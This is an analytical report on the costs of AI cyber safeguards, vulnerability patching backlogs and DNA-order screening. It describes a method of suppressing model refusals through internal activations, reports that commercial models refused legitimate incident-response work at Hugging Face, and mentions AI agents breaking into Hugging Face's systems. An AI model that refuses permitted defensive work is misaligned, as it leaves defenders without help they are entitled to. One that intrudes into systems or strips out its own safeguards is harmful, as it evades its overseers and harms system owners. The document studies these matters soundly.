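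A program counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm unable to". Three of the researchers checked 200 of its decisions by hand. The program had flagged 50% of these responses, but the researchers judged only 35% to be refusals, so the paper describes its rates as upper bounds. The overall rate may not be too high, however, because the sample probably over-represented flagged responses, which made up only about 12% of the full set. The published agreement figures imply that about 35% of the flagged responses in the sample were not refusals, and that about 5% of the unflagged ones were. Applying those shares to the full set removes about 100 refusals and adds about 105, which leaves the overall rate at 12%. The 5% is based on only about five responses, so the true rate could still be several points higher or lower.

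A bigger limitation is that all three models date from 2024, and developers have since changed both their models and the filters around them. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, on cyber-related tests in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones, which is a move along the marginal cost curve. A month later the company relaxed its filters. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic expected the filters on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. That figure can't be converted into a number of lost tasks without knowing how often Fable 5's filters intervened. Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, but its filters still block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs.

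### The same model with and without refusals

A refusal rate does not measure how much useful work a defender has lost, because the model might have answered a refused request poorly anyway, and it may do a job badly even when it agrees to help. In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the loss directly by comparing two open-weight models, Gemma and Qwen, with altered versions that other people had released. People make such versions by finding the pattern of internal activity that separates requests a model refuses from those it answers, then suppressing it. The altered model keeps most of its knowledge but seldom refuses.

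Refusals made little difference on diagnostic tasks. Both versions of Gemma gave usable answers about 97% of the time when asked whether code was vulnerable, what type of flaw it had and where the flaw was. Their average scores on each task differed by at most about a percentage point. The altered versions of both models were slightly better at naming the vulnerable line, though none of the four versions ranked it first in much more than 10% of cases.

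The gap was much larger for writing patches. Li and colleagues asked each version of Gemma to fix 59 real flaws in Java programs, worded the request for each flaw in three ways, and ran the resulting patches through a series of checks.

| Stage reached, out of 177 attempts | Original model | Refusals suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Usable patch | 53 (29.9%) | 120 (67.8%) |
| Patch applies to the code | 44 (24.9%) | 115 (65.0%) |
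| Patched program compiles | 16 (9.0%) | 58 (32.8%) |
| Patch stops the known attack | 3 (1.7%) | 12 (6.8%) |
| Patched program passes all tests | 2 (1.1%) | 6 (3.4%) |

Suppressing refusals yielded 67 more usable patches but only four more working ones (six instead of two). A maintainer would have had to test and reject most of the extra patches, so counting usable patches greatly overstates how much the refusals hurt defenders. Even the difference in working patches could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time.

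The wording of the request explains most of the early gap. The original model produced 32 usable patches from 59 flaws when the request used neutral language, 13 when it mentioned an authorised security review, and 8 when it used professional security terms. Li and colleagues then tried neutral requests in Python and in C and C++ as well. Across all three languages, the original model produced 15 working fixes and the altered model 10, out of 195 attempts each. A defender who knows how to phrase a request may therefore lose nothing. An automated agent is in a worse position because its instructions often describe it as an authorised security tool, and it may not rephrase its requests.

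These results come from fairly small models running on the researchers' own equipment, without the separate filters that commercial providers add. Altering the models may also have changed more than their refusals. The study is still the closest thing to a controlled measurement of the security benefit lost to restrictions, and it suggests that the loss depends heavily on the task and the wording.

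### Hugging Face's locked-out investigators

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models were responsible. The investigators first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

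The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. They used the model to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face reports that this took hours, when it would usually take days.

The case shows that safeguards can block urgent, legitimate defensive work, but not how much defenders lose as a result. The comparison of hours with days is between AI and the usual methods, not between GLM-5.2 and the models that refused. Nobody ran the same records through an unblocked Opus to see whether it would have been faster or more accurate. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for the time lost in switching or any resulting harm. The security research group Cisco Talos says the switch delayed the response, but gives no measurement. If GLM-5.2 was an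 adequate substitute, Hugging Face may have lost only the time it took to change tools.

Hugging Face could change tools more easily than most organisations because its business is hosting open-weight models. A hospital might have had no other model to switch to. Cisco Talos warns that specialised chips can take months to obtain and that most security teams lack people who can run a large model. Teams can rent computing capacity instead of buying chips, but dedicated capacity is often scarce. They can also keep the commercial model for everyday work and send only refused requests to a smaller private one, but then they have to maintain two systems.

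Not all of that expense would count as a cost of restriction. Hugging Face notes that using its own servers also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, from leaving the company. If an organisation would have wanted a private model for that reason anyway, the EPA's baseline method would exclude the model's price. Hugging Face advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, and adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

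### Letting verified defenders through

Gated access, which relaxes the filter for users the developer has checked, should reduce the losses from restriction in security, as it does in biology. The size of the reduction depends on who qualifies and how long they wait for access.

Defense Access, the lowest tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, covers the kind of work that the filters blocked at Hugging Face. Individuals, including bug hunters and volunteers who maintain open-source software, can apply if they have a paid account. Anthropic asks them for government ID and sometimes a live photograph. Organisations supply their business registration and describe their security work.

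Red Team Access requires more proof. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a recent flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certificates, and supply a client reference or similar evidence. Two talented researchers could therefore be rejected just because their company is less than a year old. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the top tier.

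Anthropic says some organisations may not qualify for any access because their main business is not cyber defence, because it cannot confirm who they are, or because someone in their country might force them to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These rules probably prevent some misuse, but they also exclude some honest defenders because of where they work.

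Approval covers an organisation's own systems by default. A security company needs a separate approval to use the models for clients, which takes about a week, and products that let clients prompt the model directly are not yet eligible. These limits matter for small hospitals and businesses that buy their security from outside firms. Most members must also let Anthropic retain their data, which could deter teams that handle stolen credentials.

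Waiting times seem to be falling for the simplest cases. The two-day target for Defense Access is down from the seven business days Anthropic aimed for in early October 2026, though both figures are targets, not measured waits. Customers who use the Mythos models through another company's cloud wait about five more business days after approval. Two days is a short wait for a planned project, but Hugging Face finished its analysis in hours, so gated access helps with incident response only if defenders applied before the incident.

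OpenAI opened its programme earlier and to more people. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026) and in April began expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations that then had access to Mythos Preview. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two companies were offering different models, and Mythos Preview, the more dangerous one, may have justified tighter restrictions.

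OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two levels. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on some models, but only businesses can apply for Daybreak Red. OpenAI reduces refusals on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only at the Red level. An independent researcher can therefore pass every check open to individuals and still face the same safeguards as the general public on those models.

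Mistakes in verification can also harm defenders. In August 2026 OpenAI allowed no retry or appeal after a failed check and gave no target time for access. It also acknowledged that its own technical error had led it to withdraw Blue access from some individuals, who had to reapply with no guarantee of success. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Both companies warn that approved users may still run into blocks.

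### From 50 partners to individual applicants

Developers can widen access in steps, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models. It started with the partners in Project Glasswing, who soon found flaws faster than they fixed them, and gave other defenders access over the following six months.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 organisations | Use Mythos Preview directly |
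| June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Use Mythos Preview directly, after meeting security requirements |
| August | Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans | Have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches |
| October | Verified organisations and individuals | Use Mythos 5.1 directly, within the limits of their tier |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, the first 200 partners were 0.1% of those who need them. Their share of the benefit was probably much larger, because Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. For most of the June group, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

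If Anthropic ranked applicants well, each new group adds less defensive value than the one before, and probably makes misuse harder to prevent. Excluding the next group would then sacrifice a great deal of defensive value while only a handful of defenders had access, and less as more were let in. But the ranking considered how many people an attack on each organisation could harm, which is different from how much the model would help that organisation. A power company with a large security team may gain less from Mythos than a volunteer maintainer who has no security team. Individual maintainers did not get direct access until October, about six months after the first partners.

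The August step restricted the model's output instead of its users. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes when a malicious user can steer the model directly. A customer who can only receive a suggested patch or a security alert has far less opportunity to steer it. Anthropic also promised $35 million in usage credits for groups that secure open-source software.

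This form of restriction may hinder defenders very little in routine scanning, since a patch is what they want. The restriction is less suited to an investigation like Hugging Face's, where the analyst has to ask a series of questions and cannot specify the output in advance. A suggested patch can also help an attacker, because it points to the flaw. Anthropic limits the scans to code the customer owns, which reduces that risk as long as Anthropic can tell who owns the code.

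### The missing measurements

A planner drawing the restriction curve for cyber defence would still lack most of the numbers, starting with how often current models refuse each type of real defensive work. Students in a competition face realistic pressure, but their mix of work differs from that of a bank's security team. Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a refusal. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests AI agents, counts a refusal on the offensive benchmark Cybench only if the agent also failed the task. On the defensive benchmark BOTS v1, it counts any refusal, even if the agent went on to earn points. Each rule has its uses, but comparing the two rates directly would make defenders look worse off than they are.

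Developers could easily supply the second number, because they know when each applicant applied, when they replied and how many applicants they turned down. The median wait, the wait for the slowest tenth and the rejection rate for each kind of applicant would be much more informative than a target.

Switching costs are harder to observe because they fall on the defenders. They include the price of keeping a second model ready, the staff time to test it and any loss of quality when the team uses it. Cisco Talos recommends that organisations monitor how often their models refuse. If organisations also recorded whether each refusal led to a rephrased request, a different tool, manual work or an abandoned task, they could estimate what refusals cost them.

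The harm caused by delay may matter most. In an invented example, a security team sends a model 10,000 requests a year and the model refuses 12% of them. If each refusal takes five minutes of an analyst's time, at $60 an hour, the annual loss is $6,000. If once in ten years a refusal during an intrusion also delays the team by ten hours, and each hour lets the attacker do another $10,000 of damage, that adds an average of $10,000 a year, more than all the routine refusals together. A good substitute for the model might cut the ten-hour delay to one hour.

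An experiment could replace the invented ten hours with a measured delay. Researchers could give records of past intrusions to three groups of similarly skilled investigators and measure how long each group takes to produce a correct account of the intrusion. The first group would use a commercial model with its normal filters, the second would use the same model with verified access, and the third would use an open-weight model. The difference between the first two groups' times would be the delay caused by the filters, and the difference between the last two would show how well the open-weight model substitutes for verified access.

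## What does it cost to find, fix and install patches?

A model that looks for flaws in software produces a list of suspected flaws. Someone has to triage each one by checking whether it is real, new and serious. The finder then discloses the flaw, usually in private, to the software's maintainers, who write and release a patch. Every organisation that runs the software must then install the patch to be protected. AI has cut the cost of discovery far more than the cost of the later stages, so most of the marginal cost of patching now comes after the flaw is found.

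### From a suspected flaw to a released patch

The clearest public price for finding and fixing flaws with AI comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, concluded in August 2025. The finalists' AI systems worked without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Each task covered a piece of software rather than a single flaw, so $152 is not the price of a patch. The organisers also knew where the planted flaws were, which made answers easier to check.

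Newer figures measure how many flaws are found and how long the work takes, rather than what it costs. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Project Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in a month, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model two versions earlier.

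Triage is slower. Stenberg (2025), the lead developer of curl, an open-source data-transfer program with billions of installations, writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved several of the project's seven security maintainers. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) gives a similar range and adds that better reports take longer to assess, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. Assuming the average report takes four hours of work at $60 an hour, triage costs $240 per report, more than the total cost of an average DARPA task.

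The cost per confirmed flaw is higher still, because most reports don't describe a vulnerability. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service called OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. At $240 each, assessing the 45 reports would cost $10,800, or $2,160 per confirmed flaw. That figure overstates the waste, because the ordinary bugs were worth fixing and the team had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability.

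Disclosure adds a delay. By custom, finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if the maintainer releases one sooner. This delay gives users time to update, but until they do, anyone else who finds the flaw can exploit it.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest cases and the true average is longer. AI can write some of the patches. At curl, a few suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through a long report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the email arrived, the team still had to address 11 of the 41 real problems.

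### What became of 38,000 candidates

Anthropic (2026) runs a public dashboard that tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software. It is the largest dataset on what happens to flaws after they are found.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | +14,947 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +3,491 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +532 |
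| Reported but still unpatched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +2,959 |

In an average week between those dates, the models added about 640 candidates, maintainers received about 150 reports and they released about 23 patches. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the unpatched reports. That forecast is too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent and some maintainers release fixes without announcing them. Still, the pace of patching barely changed. The dashboard showed 421 patches in early September, so maintainers released between 20 and 27 a week both before and after that date, while the backlog kept growing.

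A second queue has formed at Anthropic. Six outside security firms check candidates by reproducing each flaw, judging its severity and writing a report for the maintainer. By November they had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers by this route. Somebody had already reported some of the others. Anthropic acknowledges that many more were real flaws still waiting to be reported, because it and the firms lacked the capacity.

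The company has therefore started sending more reports without the check, to maintainers who agree to receive them. Poireault put the number of unverified reports at nearly 5,000 in early October. The November dashboard showed only 3,225, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company had stopped counting some reports it withdrew and many it found to be duplicates of its own. This suggests that roughly a third of the unverified reports should not have gone out. A maintainer who receives the same flaw twice must repeat at least part of the triage, while the finder saves the cost of a check.

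### 217 fixes or 629?

The number of patches is disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". Its count is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of flaws and their statuses. Anthropic's figure of 629 counts every flaw patched since it was reported, whether or not the maintainer replied. The share of flaws patched depends even more on which flaws are included in the total.

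| | Share of 37,966 candidates | Share of 5,087 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 629 patched, according to the dashboard | 1.7% | 12.4% |

The share of reported flaws that get fixed is the right measure of how well maintainers cope, because they can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. The share of candidates that get fixed measures the whole process from discovery to repair, but it would never reach 100% even with perfect maintainers, because the candidates include every crash and hypothesis the models produced.

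The two counts of reported flaws are nearly the same. VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger shows 4,866 flaws reported but not fixed and 217 fixed, for a total of 5,083, four fewer than Anthropic's. About 412 flaws that the dashboard counts as patched must therefore be listed in the ledger as reported but not fixed.

Delay may explain part of this. Perhaps a flaw gets the "fixed" label in the ledger only once its disclosure window has closed, some 45 days after the patch. The ledger names a project only when that window closes, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, could trace the 202 fixes then in the ledger to 113 named projects. But the dashboard already showed 421 patches when Garrity wrote in September. Eight weeks later, most of those windows should have closed, but the ledger had gained only 15 fixes.

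VulnCheck's own research also suggests that 217 is too low, since it traced 442 CVEs (entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities) to Anthropic. A CVE doesn't prove that a patch exists, and one flaw can have two CVEs, but maintainers commonly publish a CVE along with the fix. 629 is probably closer to the true number, though Anthropic's records should be consistent.

In the ledger, "duplicate" means that the flaw matched another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck misreads the term in another of its criticisms, taking the rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600 in two months, as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic delayed acting on them.

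VulnCheck's argument about severity is stronger. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. VulnCheck also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are true positives. The outside firms calculated this from the 17% of candidates they had reviewed, and they count a flaw as real even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it. At curl, 41 of 45 unchecked findings (91%) were real problems, but only 11% met the maintainers' standard for a vulnerability. The models seem good at finding defects but poor at judging which ones matter for security.

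Both sides have a commercial interest. VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, and Garrity's September article ends with an invitation to try the product. Anthropic sells the models and a service that uses them to scan code. Cornelißen, who compared the two sets of numbers in *Glasswing* (2026), also runs a small scanning service.

All of these counts leave out the partners' work on their own software. Microsoft or Cisco can find a flaw with Mythos and patch it without disclosing that Mythos found it. Mozilla, one of many partners, made 271 fixes in one version of Firefox, more than all the fixes VulnCheck counts. If most partners behaved at all like Mozilla, Project Glasswing has produced far more than 629 fixes, but outsiders can't tell how many. The 12.4% figure describes open-source maintainers who receive reports from strangers, so it is a poor guide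 to what repairs cost inside a large company.

### Why cheap discovery makes repair more expensive

A simple model of a queue shows how discovery can raise the cost of repair without making any single repair harder. Suppose a team can handle 10 reports a week, one at a time. Reports arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. If μ is the number the team can handle in a week and λ is the number that arrive, the average time from arrival to completion, in weeks, is

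W = 1 / (μ − λ)

This is the standard result for a queue with one server, random arrivals and exponentially distributed handling times. It holds only while λ is less than μ.

| Reports arriving per week | Average time per report | Average number on hand | Total delay added by one more report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 | 0.4 weeks |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 | 2.5 weeks |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 | 10 weeks |
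| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 | 40 weeks |
| 12 | keeps growing | grows by 2 a week | no limit |

The last column shows the total delay that one more report adds, which is μ/(μ − λ)². At 9.5 arrivals a week, one more report waits two weeks and delays the other reports by a combined 38 weeks. At 8 arrivals a week, the total is only 2.5 weeks. Increasing arrivals by less than a fifth therefore makes the delay from one more report 16 times as large, even though the report takes the same hours of work.

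An incorrect report still takes up a place in the queue. Teams can reduce the effect by handling the most serious flaws first, but someone has to read each report to find out how serious it is, and inflated severity ratings make that harder.

In 2025 curl received three or four security reports a week. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* (2026) describes a stretch of October 2026 when about ten arrived each day, roughly 20 times the 2025 rate. He spent most of a week sorting, answering and fixing them, and the project had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that ignoring the reports would not help, because most are now accurate and a real flaw leaves users exposed whoever found it. Curl also receives more AI-assisted patches of uneven quality, which somebody has to review. The project now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes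 at a time.

Since 26 October curl has taken reports of low and medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes the change entirely to the flood of reports. Outsiders can now help assess and repair these flaws, which in effect raises μ. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity, so the change covers nearly all the work. But attackers can also read about the flaws before a patch exists. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for minor flaws, provided the team rarely mistakes a serious flaw for a minor one.

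Other maintainers stopped work for a while. The OpenJS Foundation supports widely used JavaScript projects, and its team that assigns CVE numbers published 146 CVEs between January and late October 2026, compared with three in all of 2025. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that the team paused all security work from 17 September to 6 October, except watching for emergencies, and that none occurred. Unpaid volunteers do most of the security work in the JavaScript world, and the team wanted to show them that they could rest.

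In the queue model, a team with less spare capacity takes longer to recover from a pause. After three weeks off, the team with 8 arrivals a week has 24 extra reports and can reduce that backlog by two a week, so it needs 12 weeks to catch up. The team with 9.5 arrivals needs more than a year. But a break may be worth the delay if it keeps a volunteer from quitting, because losing one maintainer in ten would permanently lower μ from 10 to 9, and the second team would never catch up.

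Companies that repair their own code seem to patch flaws much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, they used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 700 a week. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to these customers fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. Part of the gap may be due to how easy the flaws were to fix or how many companies took part, but Anthropic reported neither. Even so, the comparison suggests that the marginal cost of repair depends at least as much on who owns the code as on how difficult the flaw is.

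The same formula shows why a little more funding for maintainers can shorten the wait considerably. With 9.5 reports arriving each week, raising the team's capacity from 10 to 11 cuts the average time from two weeks to about five days. Finders can also help by checking reports before sending them. If that removes enough bad reports to bring arrivals down to 8 a week, the average falls to half a week with capacity still at 10. Cornelißen's service checks each flaw and supplies a proof before contacting anyone, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. The sample is small, covering only 15 projects, and the figure comes from the service itself. Checking still takes time, but it moves the work from an overloaded volunteer to a finder who may be able to hire more people.

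Much of the funding on offer is less useful than cash. Anthropic's $35 million for open-source security, for example, comes as usage credits. In cash, it would pay for about 580,000 hours of work at $60 an hour. Credits can reduce a maintainer's workload if the model sorts reports or drafts patches well, but a project that spends them on more scanning will add to its backlog of reports. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process and triage reports, which is closer to the help they lack.

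### Installing the patch

A released patch protects nobody until users install it. Alspach (2026), in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, reports that many companies take weeks or months to do so, and that progress since April has been uneven. Part of the delay comes from caution, since a company usually tests a patch on a few machines first, then finds a time when restarting the rest won't be too disruptive.

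Suppose testing and installing one patch takes a company 20 hours of staff time at $60 an hour, and restarting the system costs $2,000 in lost business. Ten patches installed separately cost $32,000. If the company installs them together and restarts once, they cost $14,000. Installing patches together on regular maintenance days is therefore much cheaper, but some patches have to wait.

An update can also break the system it was meant to protect. In November 2026, several large American systems failed within a week. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) collects their operators' explanations.

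| System | Operator's explanation |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A bug in a July update to its network gateway servers |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Maintenance by a contractor who was replacing copper wiring with fibre |
| Apple's iCloud and other services | A faulty internal update |
| Chase bank | A "technical issue" |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance |

None of these explanations mentions a patch for a flaw that AI had found. The closest link is to outages at the NSA and elsewhere. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed them to security patches that followed a flaw in the programming language PHP, according to *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (Price and Claman, 2026). Senator Mark Warner blamed the pressure to patch enormous numbers of AI-discovered flaws at once. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that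 tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, found growing support for that view among lawmakers. Administration witnesses repeatedly cited patching at a congressional hearing, but they did not say that AI had found the flaws, and Clayton described the outages as unrelated to one another.

Most of the failures happened while somebody was changing or repairing something, which is good evidence that changing a system can bring it down. The evidence that AI caused the changes is much weaker. A contractor replacing cables would have done that work without Mythos. Claims Journal's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages as Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026) reports that Clayton expects more disruption as companies and agencies replace ageing systems, but some of that disruption would also happen without AI.

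The Microsoft outage gives a rough idea of the cost of a bad update to a system that many others depend on. Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, collected estimates of the insured losses. O'Hanlon (2026), in *Global Microsoft outage losses will be less than £75m*, reports a lower estimate from the risk-modelling company CyberCube, which thought losses would probably stay below $100 million, with an upper bound of $350 million. Insured losses exclude customers who had no cover or whose losses were too small to claim, so the total was higher. A few more days of testing might not have prevented the outage, because the bug had been in place since July.

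### The cost of waiting

On 5 November 2026 the developers of OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to remote computers, fixed a flaw that let an attacker into some machines without a valid password. *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Previdian recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaw less than nine hours after the CVE appeared. At least one attacker gained full control of a decoy machine Previdian had set up. A company that waited a day to test the patch would still have been vulnerable when the attacks began.

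This was an extreme case in some ways, since the flaw was trivial to exploit and needed only one connection. It affected only certain Linux systems, mainly Alpine Linux and its relatives, and Previdian had counted just eight attempts by the next day, all from one address. For exploited flaws in general, VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation was longer, at 80 days in the first half of 2026. But that was down from 120 days in 2025, so companies have less time to patch than they used to.

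A company can weigh the risk of installing a faulty update against the risk of a break-in while it tests the update. In a hypothetical example, a faulty update would cost the company $1 million and a break-in would cost it $5 million. One day of testing lowers the chance of installing a faulty update from 1% to 0.5%, which saves $5,000 on average. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in through the unpatched flaw during that day is below 0.1%.

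For most flaws the chance is far lower than that. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found only two that attackers had exploited, and even those attacks would not have reached every company that runs the software. The chance was probably far above 0.1% for the OpenSSH flaw on a vulnerable machine that anyone on the internet could reach, so it was right to install the patch at once and accept the risk of a fault.

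A company that can tell which flaws need urgent patching and which can wait will pay much less than one that rushes every patch. Lichtenberg cites a recount that found 89,849 CVEs published from January to October 2026, more than twice as many as in the same months of 2025, but little growth in the number that needed urgent patching. If that continues, the cost of emergency installation should rise much more slowly than the number of flaws. But Rocky Giglio, the founder of Cloud Security Pros, told Alspach that attackers can use AI to chain several flaws into one attack, including minor ones that a company has left for later. The more often such attacks succeed, the fewer patches a company can safely leave until its next maintenance day.

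## What do screening and early detection cost?

Companies that make DNA to order can use software to flag suspicious orders cheaply, but, like curl's maintainers, they then need people to work out which ones matter. An AI model might help someone design a dangerous virus, but that person would still need the physical DNA, so checking orders can prevent harm even when the model is freely available. If screening fails, a health agency may still catch an outbreak early by testing sewage or nose swabs for genetic material from new pathogens. Researchers have estimated the cost of parts of both defences.

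### How a company screens an order

Screening covers both the sequence and the customer. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes the protocol that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, requires its members to follow. Software searches a public database of known sequences for the closest match to each order. If the match belongs to a harmful pathogen, the software flags the order and the company's experts review it. The company also has to confirm that the customer is who they claim to be and has a good reason to want the sequence, by looking up their employer, email domain and past publications and checking them against sanctions lists.

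Many flagged orders are harmless. In June 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ordered three plasmids (small rings of DNA) containing the sequences that laboratory tests use to detect mpox, smallpox and related viruses. The supplier flagged the smallpox sequence and put NIST through follow-up customer checks. NIST then placed the same order with other suppliers, which handled it differently. The delay a legitimate customer faces therefore depends partly on the supplier.

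### What one flagged order costs

Screening software is fairly cheap, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), but reviewing ambiguous sequences generally takes highly skilled people. SecureDNA offers automated screening for free.

*AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) summarises an experiment by Acelas, Palya and colleagues that gives the most precise figures for customer checks. They paired each of 41 customer profiles with a simulated order for a dangerous sequence, and had people and five AI models investigate the customers. A check by hand cost $14.04, or about 16 minutes at the assumed wage of $54 an hour. With AI it cost $1.18, of which $0.23 was for gathering the information and the rest was for about a minute of a person's time to read the AI's report and decide. The best model passed 90% of the tests, compared with about 80% for the human screeners,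 but 41 profiles is a small sample. The models also missed more warning signs in the email addresses of Chinese customers, who more often use personal accounts.

A real flagged order probably takes more than 16 minutes to screen. Acelas, in *AI to screen DNA orders*, reports that companies spend up to several hours of trained staff time on a flagged order, and cites a 2015 estimate that following up with customers takes 87% of screening time. Three hours at $54 an hour would cost $162. If the 16-minute check is one part of those three hours, AI reduces the cost of a flagged order by only 8%, because staff still have to write to the customer, wait for an answer and judge it.

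The table below shows the annual costs for an invented company that receives 100,000 orders a year, all legitimate, and flags 1% of them. The software price of $1.40 follows from the summary's statement that customer checks cost about ten times as much per order as sequence screening. The cost of delay is a guess.

| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence screening | 100,000 orders × $1.40 | $140,000 |
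| Staff time | 1,000 flagged orders × $162 | $162,000 |
| Delay to customers | 1,000 flagged orders × 2 days × $100 a day | $200,000 |
| Total | | $502,000 |

Screening costs about $5 per order on average, but a flagged order costs $362 in staff time and delay. The delay is the largest item in the table, but it would not appear in the company's accounts because customers bear that cost.

### The rules in the US, UK and EU

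NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy, issued by the White House on 5 November 2026, that makes screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences. Recipients must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that print them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

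Some of the cost falls on people who neither make nor order DNA. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that the new US policy on synthetic DNA will create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Universities have good reason to be cautious, since one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution and offenders can lose federal funding for up to five years. NIST must write the standards and test the software, but its duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide.

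Privately funded laboratories and companies are exempt, so a supplier that sells only to them can skip screening and charge less than a competitor that pays for it. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap, and major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market.

The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of a Biotech Act, which will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

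### Why the average cost misleads

The $5 average describes a large company that screens the easiest orders. Further steps may cost far more.

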